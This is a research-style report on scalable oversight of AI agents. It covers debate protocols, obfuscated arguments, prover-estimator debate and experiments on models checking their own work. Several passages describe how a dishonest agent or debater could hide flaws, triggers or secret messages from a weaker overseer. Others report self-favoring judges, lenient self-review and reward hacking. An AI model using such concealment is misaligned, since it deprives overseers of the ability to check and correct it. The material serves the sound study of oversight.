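Several encryption systems rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is finding the grid point closest to a given position. In November 2026 cryptographers had to reconsider some of their assumptions about lattices after Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for problems on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm's running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) concluded that two standard structured-lattice problems can no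 longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack on lattices without the extra structure. The panel regarded this as evidence that those lattices are secure. It also mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices, which use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers.

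Factoring is harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the systems affected. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin noted that the US National Security Agency still accepts RSA encryption, which depends on the difficulty of factoring, if the numbers have at least 3,072 bits. He inferred that AI had probably made no progress on factoring. But Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the basis of another widely used kind of encryption, is affected.

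If someone finds a fast way to factor, the example of the two secret primes will no longer work, but an agent could hide its secrets with a different function. The asymmetry between producing and locating holds as long as any one-way function exists. The theorem about circuits is easier to undermine because it also needs an obfuscator. The construction that Christiano and colleagues cite, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, relies partly on elliptic curves, so a general attack on these would weaken the case for the theorem.

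### From hard cases to trained agents

If one-way functions exist, no overseer with realistic computing power can recognize every exploit on every task. If factoring is hard, the 2,000-bit number with secret factors is enough to show this. But these results concern the worst case, and people often solve ordinary cases of problems that are very hard in the worst case. Chip designers, for example, routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, apart from breaking codes, few practical problems remain that would require P = NP to solve. Copies of an agent may therefore become very good at finding flaws that nobody deliberately hid, even if they cannot recover well-encrypted secrets.

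The theorems also don't show that training would produce an agent that uses such constructions. Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely that ordinary training would lead to anything like their attack on circuits. Training changes a network in small steps and favors those that raise the reward, but half of an encryption scheme is usually useless. They considered it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a less formal sense, which might be enough to hide a trigger.

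But an agent that already knows cryptography doesn't have to discover it through training. Computing SHA-256 takes a line or two of code in most programming languages, so a capable agent could produce a well-hidden secret as soon as it had a reason to. Often it would have no reason, because a secret message doesn't make a summary score higher. The agent gains most from a secret when honest work takes a lot of effort and an easier substitute looks the same, as in Christiano's oracle model.

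## Debate between two copies

Most flaws in an agent's work won't be encrypted secrets, but a copy that finds an ordinary flaw may have no reason to report it, and a judge may not know whether to believe it. Debate is a training method meant to solve both problems. One copy of the agent defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge who knows less than either decides which one wins. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described debate on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one way to create an overseer that knows everything the model knows.

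*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic rules. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so a debater that spots a flaw in its opponent's case gains by exposing it. Developers train a network by having it debate itself. After training, they can use its opening answer and skip the debate.

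In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided too early might pick the wrong place, so the debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. A complete case for either place would branch into dozens of arguments, but the debaters pursue only the branch they think the answer depends on, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

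The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether this is true. When the debaters are copies of one agent, the claim is close to the symmetry argument, except that the second copy earns a reward for refuting the lie.

### What debate can do in theory

To find out how much a judge could learn from a debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Without help, such a judge can answer only the questions in P, which are those a quick algorithm can answer. If one agent supplies a witness, the judge can answer any question in NP. If a second agent may reply, the judge can also deal with questions of the form "Is there a statement that no reply can refute?", and each further turn adds another layer. The first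 debater can win a debate about a question q exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the statements the two debaters make in turn, and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the first debater wins. The formula means that the first debater can win whatever the opponent replies at each turn. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and co-NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

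Suppose, for example, that one debater claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge has time to test only one number. The debater has to say how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above, and the two figures must add up to 78,500. The correct figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of the debater's figures is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The debater then has to split that half of the range in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

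The opponent can point to the wrong half only if it knows the true count for each half. A computer can easily count the primes below a million, but counting the primes up to 200 bits long takes about 2^100 steps with the best method Irving and colleagues knew of. Their theorem assumes debaters who can do such counts, so it doesn't show what happens when two equally able debaters both have limits. They called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

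### Experiments with human debaters

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described how a team at OpenAI had tested debate with people in every role. Two people who understood a physics puzzle well argued about it, one honestly and one for a wrong answer, and a judge who didn't understand it had to pick the right answer. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and require careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

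The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. A smaller advantage for honesty might have been statistically significant, but it wouldn't have shown that dishonest debaters were at a fundamental disadvantage.

The first debates were free-form exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation back to the strongest part of their case. The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each side broke its argument into a few claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The winner of the last round won the debate.

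Dishonest debaters then took advantage of ambiguous words. In a puzzle about an iceberg with trapped air, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills from the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could choose whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

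The team solved this by letting debaters cross-examine a saved copy of their opponent. The copy is saved when the opponent makes a statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked. The honest debater can ask it whether "the iceberg" includes the air and then attack whichever step the answer makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows witnesses of exponential length. The proof relies on the debaters being copies of each other, because each then knows how the other would answer.

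The team could not save copies of human debaters, so it devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could replay the debate from the point where the ambiguous word first appeared. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

By the end of 2020, the rules were more elaborate. A debater had to give up a little of its score to choose the next claim, which discouraged it from asking the same question forever. Either side could also make the next round about whether a set of true claims gave a misleading impression. The researchers recruited judges online and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

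### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination and the other rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes had already found a case where the honest debater didn't know. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, and was sure that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from each. Otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

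In *Debate update*, published in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that this was a general problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Such an argument is long and reaches a wrong conclusion, but neither debater can locate the faulty step.

The dishonest debater supports the wrong answer with plausible claims, without knowing whether they are true, then supports each of those claims the same way. At least one claim must be false, but any particular claim is probably true. In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic version, the number of claims doubles at each level and exactly one claim at the bottom is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Ten levels produce 1,024 claims at the bottom, so an honest debater who challenges one at random has about a 0.1%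 chance of picking the false one.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has factors but not what they are. The honest debater runs such a test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime.

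If RSA-2048 is not prime, it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

One of these claims is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, and the honest debater can only guess which, since a debater who could always choose the correct side could factor RSA-2048. If the honest debater guesses wrong, the rest of the debate is about a range that contains no factor. If the guess is correct, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and the honest debater has to guess again. After ten rounds, the chance that the debate is still about a range containing the factor is about one in a thousand.

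The dishonest debater can also imitate the honest debater's complaint by claiming that the proof about the test must contain a mistake it can't locate. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that some step in the other's argument is wrong but can't say which. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and a step checked in the dishonest one almost certainly will be too.

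Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than finding a factor of a huge number. The judge would then count the failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, without counting the failure to find a factor as evidence that the number has none. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on searching a huge range in this way.

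They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. Honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long, with around 30 claims each when less than half written out. One mistake could invalidate the whole argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If a complete argument had 60 claims and a judge was 99% sure of each, with independent errors, the judge could be only about 55% sure all were true. A judge who distrusted every long argument would therefore reject many honest ones.

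### Why equal ability does not help

In Christiano's oracle model, the agent knows the hidden string z and a copy doesn't. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the honest debater knows everything its opponent knows, including that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. The remedies for informed oversight therefore don't help. A complete log of the dishonest debater's thinking wouldn't show where the flaw is, and cross-examining a saved copy wouldn't either.

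The copy recognizes the exploit, as the symmetry argument predicts, but it has no evidence the judge can check. It can tell the judge that the conclusion is wrong, but the other debater will say it is right, and the judge can't tell which to believe. Recognizing an exploit is useful in a debate only if the debater can also prove it to a less capable judge.

A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may feel, after hundreds of earlier problems, that an approach to a new one will get messy, but have no argument for this that a judge could follow.

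Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw in it. An argument can meet this condition if it is short, or if it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is faulty, 3,000 random checks will find it about 95% of the time. A million-step argument with one faulty step would need about three million checks for the same chance. But if the million-step argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 30 random checks will find a fault in a failed argument about 96% of the time.

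They also stated this conclusion in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, not everything in PSPACE. MA (Merlin–Arthur) is a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness and has to be right only with high probability. In practice, the debaters must have enough computing power to check the whole argument themselves, but then they could write it out and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step.

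Many things that experts know don't meet this condition. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Part of the expert's confidence comes from concepts and instincts learned from experience. A trained network may likewise have learned to answer a question quickly even though any argument a person could follow would be enormously long. According to Barnes, iterated amplification has the same difficulty. A person coordinating copies may split a question into smaller ones that the copies can't answer, and nobody can always tell such a split from a good one without checking every branch.

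### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) showed that debate can work with a limited honest debater if the whole argument is available. Suppose a procedure settles a question, and a person could judge each of its steps. One debater carries out the procedure and writes down every step. The other repeats the work and points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

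For a procedure that takes T steps, an honest debater can do its part in about T log T steps, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. If the procedure has a million steps, that is roughly 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. A dishonest debater can't hide a mistake from the honest one, because the honest debater can check everything.

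Real judgments are often uncertain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also gave a version that uses probabilities. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding any study with a clear methodological flaw. The first debater might leave out a study and estimate that three-quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If the second debater objects, the developers ask human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. The first debater wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters.

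Uncertainty greatly increases the number of human judgments needed. That number depends on K, which measures how strongly a small change in the probability of each judgment can affect the final answer. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the one disputed judgment. Its constants made the theorem easy to prove and aren't a practical recommendation, but they show that a constant number of judgments can still be very large. The researchers also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs.

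The main limitation is that the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could in principle check. For the file-storage program from the beginning of the report, the agent would have to document how every routine works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. If an agent can see in a second that a design is unsafe, but an explanation people could check would take a billion pages, the method can't use what the agent knows. Doubly-efficient debate therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by staying within the limits that Barnes and Christiano described.

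### Making the critic estimate

Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters could examine a small part of an enormous argument without writing out the rest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep this advantage by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and argues for its answer. The estimator doesn't have to find a flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

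1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward that is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that should settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
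4. The protocol draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the result differs in the other direction. The size of the gain or loss is the size of the difference.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
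6. At the last level, a human judges the claim directly, and the same rule determines the final gain or loss.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stakes also rise from round to round.

This changes the outcome of the RSA-2048 example. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 equally likely ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The estimator has established with a primality test that the claim is false, but it hasn't identified which range contains the smaller factor. It reports that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and assigns each a 99% probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the original claim being false.

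To gain points, the prover must choose a range and say whether the estimator's 99% is too high or too low. If it picks a range at random and says 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points 1% of the time, so on average it gains nothing. In an ordinary debate, the dishonest side wins when nobody can locate the flaw, but here the prover can't expect to gain points without knowing something about where the estimator is wrong.

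### When a correct argument wins

An estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, all correct and all necessary. A dishonest estimator says there is a 90% chance that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. Its estimate is off by 90 percentage points for the conclusion but by only 0.9 points for any single step, so the honest prover can never point to a large error in any single step.

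The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. This must hold even if the errors are correlated in the worst possible way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support the drug. About ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, a random ten are wrong every time. Each supporting study is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. If each study had at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim would have at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to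 be wrong.

They proved two main results. Let d be the number of levels in the debate.

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable way of dividing up the problem, honesty earns it at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, some estimator can hold its average reward to the fraction of questions it answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. The estimator can do this even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

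With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, for example, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 of a point. A prover that answers only half of the questions correctly can earn at most about half as much. This difference is small, but it is much larger than the difference when a critic picks steps at random. In a three-level debate with 100 subclaims at each level, a random critic would follow a single error to the bottom only once in a million debates. With ρ equal to 4, the developers need on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to get a useful training signal.

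Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the estimator's computation comparable to the prover's, but their proof allows it to be a very large multiple. The bound grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per level, which makes a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. It also grows with 1/η², which is about 6.6 million when η is a tenth of the honest prover's 1/256 of a point. These figures are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need far less computation.

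The guarantee is also an average over many questions. In one form of the theorem, a successfully trained prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that the developers choose. With ε at 0.001, the prover could still be wrong on nearly one question in 200, so the theorem doesn't rule out every exploit.

The first version, published in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Three new authors found the error and fixed it in a July 2026 revision, which instead defines stability by each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong.

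### Whether the problem is solved

In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes and Christiano had asked how a judge could tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. They had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in their original report.

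Jacob Pfau, another AI safety researcher, replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find the result significant. They may have believed that such arguments could make debate reward false answers, but the theorem shows that the damage can be limited to rejecting some true answers.

Both points are compatible with the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol rejects true conclusions when the prover has only unstable arguments for them, because it can't distinguish these conclusions from false ones. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. A claim supported by many separate studies may have one, but a claim that a large program has no security holes probably doesn't, because a single faulty routine would make it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked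 proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the new protocol for less exact ones.

Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that the estimator needs to know what the prover knows. If the two have similar abilities and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context, the prover shouldn't be able to hide anything. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem meets this condition by letting the estimator consult the prover's strategy as often as it needs to. The theorem therefore applies to flaws that neither side can find, but not to a secret the prover picked at random and did not reveal, as in the oracle model.

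Another commenter asked what would happen if people had a consistent bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it could steer the debate toward ones that people misjudge, and an accurate estimator would lose points for disagreeing with their judgments. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem.

Few experiments have tested the protocol. In what they describe as its first full test, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. After each round of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to give more accurate probabilities, and after every fifth round they also trained the prover to earn more reward. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses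 or settled into debates that conveyed no useful information, and they did not learn to argue truthfully. A different form of debate training did reduce reward hacking on mathematics tasks, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

Guan and Hou argue that the small size of their models doesn't fully explain the failure. Their experiment can't establish this, because it included no larger models and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. But they also point out that a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training never reaches, and this objection applies to the theorem whatever the size of the models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing how to construct one, but every step of the construction requires the correct answers to the questions under debate, so nobody could carry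 it out.

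## Experiments on models judging their own work

Debate and every other form of amplified oversight need copies that can tell when an output is bad. Researchers can measure this ability without training an agent to fool anyone. They have a model do a task, ask the same model to judge the results, and compare its judgments with an answer key or careful people's opinions. The flaws in these experiments are ordinary mistakes or planted ones, which should be easier to catch than exploits, because training selects exploits for getting past the overseer.

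### Sensing a flaw and stating it

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in the summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each model learned both tasks together, so the critic was in effect a copy of the writer. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

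Human reviewers then searched summaries for flaws, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. People had deliberately written some of the summaries to contain a flaw that would be hard to detect. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The assisted reviewers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested, since the people who had written the flawed summaries judged 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers.

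In this experiment, the model pointed out possible flaws and a person confirmed them. The model clearly helped, but assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the intended flaws. The task takes a person about ten minutes at most.

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model:

- Generating is the average quality of the model's answers.
- Discriminating is the quality it achieves when it writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
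- Critiquing is the quality it achieves when it writes two answers and criticizes both, and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism.

Each measure ends with a single answer, so all three use the same scale. Discriminating and critiquing both beat generating, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The models could therefore recognize some of their own bad answers. On summaries and 3-SAT problems, discriminating also beat critiquing, which suggests the models could sometimes identify the worse answer without being able to name its flaw. Critiquing did better than discriminating on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

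When a model is better at recognizing flawed outputs than at explaining what is wrong with them, a copy may detect that an output is flawed but be unable to identify a specific flaw for the judge to confirm. An honest debater has a similar problem with an obfuscated argument.

Larger models were better critics of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the gap between discriminating and critiquing summaries didn't shrink with model size. Some of that gap may not reflect knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model might recognize a careless writer's style and mark a summary down without noticing anything wrong with it.

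### What a model gains by checking itself

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, reduced the comparison to one number. A model f answers each question many times (128 in their experiments), a model g scores the answers, and the researchers discard those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

gap(f, g) = accuracy of the answers that g keeps − accuracy of all of f's answers

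When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains by checking itself. If the gap is zero, discarding answers based on the model's own scores works no better than discarding them at random. The checker only gives a score, so it doesn't have to locate or confirm a flaw. Keeping an answer amounts to certifying it, although the checker provides no proof and is often wrong.

How much a model gained from filtering its own answers depended heavily on the task. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% at first and about 25.8% after filtering. Three smaller versions gained essentially nothing, although checking such a grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. On trivia questions, where a model that has learned a wrong date has nothing to check it against, the largest model was right 41% of the time and gained less than 0.3 percentage points.

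Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the checker separately. A stronger checker produced a larger gap, and a stronger generator produced a smaller one because its mistakes were harder to detect. When a model checks itself, the generator and checker change together. On mathematics problems, with some checking methods, better checking outweighed the added difficulty of detecting mistakes, and models trained with more computation removed a larger share of their remaining errors.

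Later work on newer models found less favorable results. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. They estimated how accurate a model would become if it kept answering each question until a checker accepted the answer. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 answers right and the checker accepts all 70. If the checker also accepts 10 of the 30 wrong answers, 87.5% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 25 of the wrong ones, only 73.7% are right, barely better than the 70% without checking.

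Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

One likely reason is that the newer models check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model that checks its work gives a wrong answer, it has often already missed the mistake once, and a copy may miss it for the same reason.

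A problem's difficulty is a poor guide to whether a checker will catch a wrong answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. On easier problems, checkers were more likely to accept right answers, but they weren't consistently better at rejecting wrong ones. How often they rejected wrong answers depended more on which model had written them, and stronger models made errors that were harder to spot.

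On some tasks, models can judge answers that they rarely produce themselves, as the symmetry argument requires. In one task from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to find the stretches of a genetic sequence that could code for a protein. They almost never produced a right answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. On networks of electrical resistors, however, models often failed to reconstruct the circuit and also made systematic errors when they checked answers about it.

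*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to judge their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and also better at judging other models' solutions. A small gap may therefore exist only because nobody has trained the model to check.

### Mistakes that models share

An accurate checker can be of little use if it gets the same questions wrong as the agent. Suppose two models each answer 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions, and the second model could catch about 90 of the first one's 100 errors. But if both are wrong on the same 90 questions, the second model could catch only 10.

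Raw agreement between the models doesn't separate these cases well, because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the models share 90 errors, c_obs is 0.98 and κ is about 0.89. If their errors are independent, κ is zero, even though they agree on 82% of the questions.

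Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They applied it to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

They also had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, compared with 41%).

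In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Pairs of accurate models and pairs from the same company chose the same wrong option more often. A model that judges answers by its own beliefs marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

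The questions themselves may explain some of this agreement. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and the researchers will record it as a shared error. Neither study used copies of a single model, but copies are the extreme case of similarity.

In one case from university mathematics, even a panel of different models would have failed. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an exercise asking for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by falsely claiming that polynomials in two variables have a certain algebraic property. Nearly every leading model that judged these proofs gave them 0.9 out of 1. On another exercise, judges took marks off solvers who had correctly noticed that part of the statement was false. Although the judges were supposed to certify whole proofs, they seem to have given more weight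 to the wording of the exercise than to the mathematics.

### Whether models favor their own text

A model might also overrate an output because it recognizes its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries to those written by people or by other models. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing better, their preference for it grew roughly in proportion. The models compared whole texts and didn't have to locate, confirm or rule out any particular flaw.

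A model that writes well may prefer its own summaries because they are better, so later researchers looked for fairer comparisons. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with separate judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the two rates are equal, the judge may be choosing wrong answers because the question is hard rather than because it favors its own work.

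In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), some of the ten judges gave their own work higher raw scores than other models' work, and others gave it lower ones. Kimi K2.6 rated its own work 1.09 points higher, while a small Qwen3.6 model rated its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

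But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%.

A copy acting as overseer may approve a bad medical answer out of something like favoritism, or because it has learned the same error that produced the answer. Either way the flaw gets through, which matters more for oversight than the cause. Hiding the author's name might help with favoritism, but it can't correct the error.

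### A copy with a fresh start

A copy has one clear advantage over the agent itself, because it can look at the work without having just produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same code or action both in a new conversation and directly after producing it in the same conversation. The models were often more lenient when they had just done the work.

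In a test on software repairs, a fresh reviewer rated a working repair above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own work in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it rated the work in the same response. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Simply stating that the same model had written something didn't cause this leniency, so developers can largely avoid it by starting a copy in a new conversation. These ratings are again close to certifying, since the reviewer doesn't have to name the flaw.

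*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar effect in error correction. Models often failed to fix a mistake in their own output although they could fix the identical mistake when it came from someone else. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this happened at an average rate of 64.5% across 14 open-source models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89.3%. A copy that receives the text as someone else's work can often see the mistake, so this "self-correction blind spot" isn't one that an agent and a copy overseeing it would share.

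Having one model check an answer in several ways also helps. In *Mind the Gap*, the largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points on mathematics from each of three checking methods, and 3.65 points when an answer had to pass all three. Zhou and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped checkers, but Khullar and colleagues found that it didn't consistently make models less lenient toward their own actions.

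### A copy or a different reviewer

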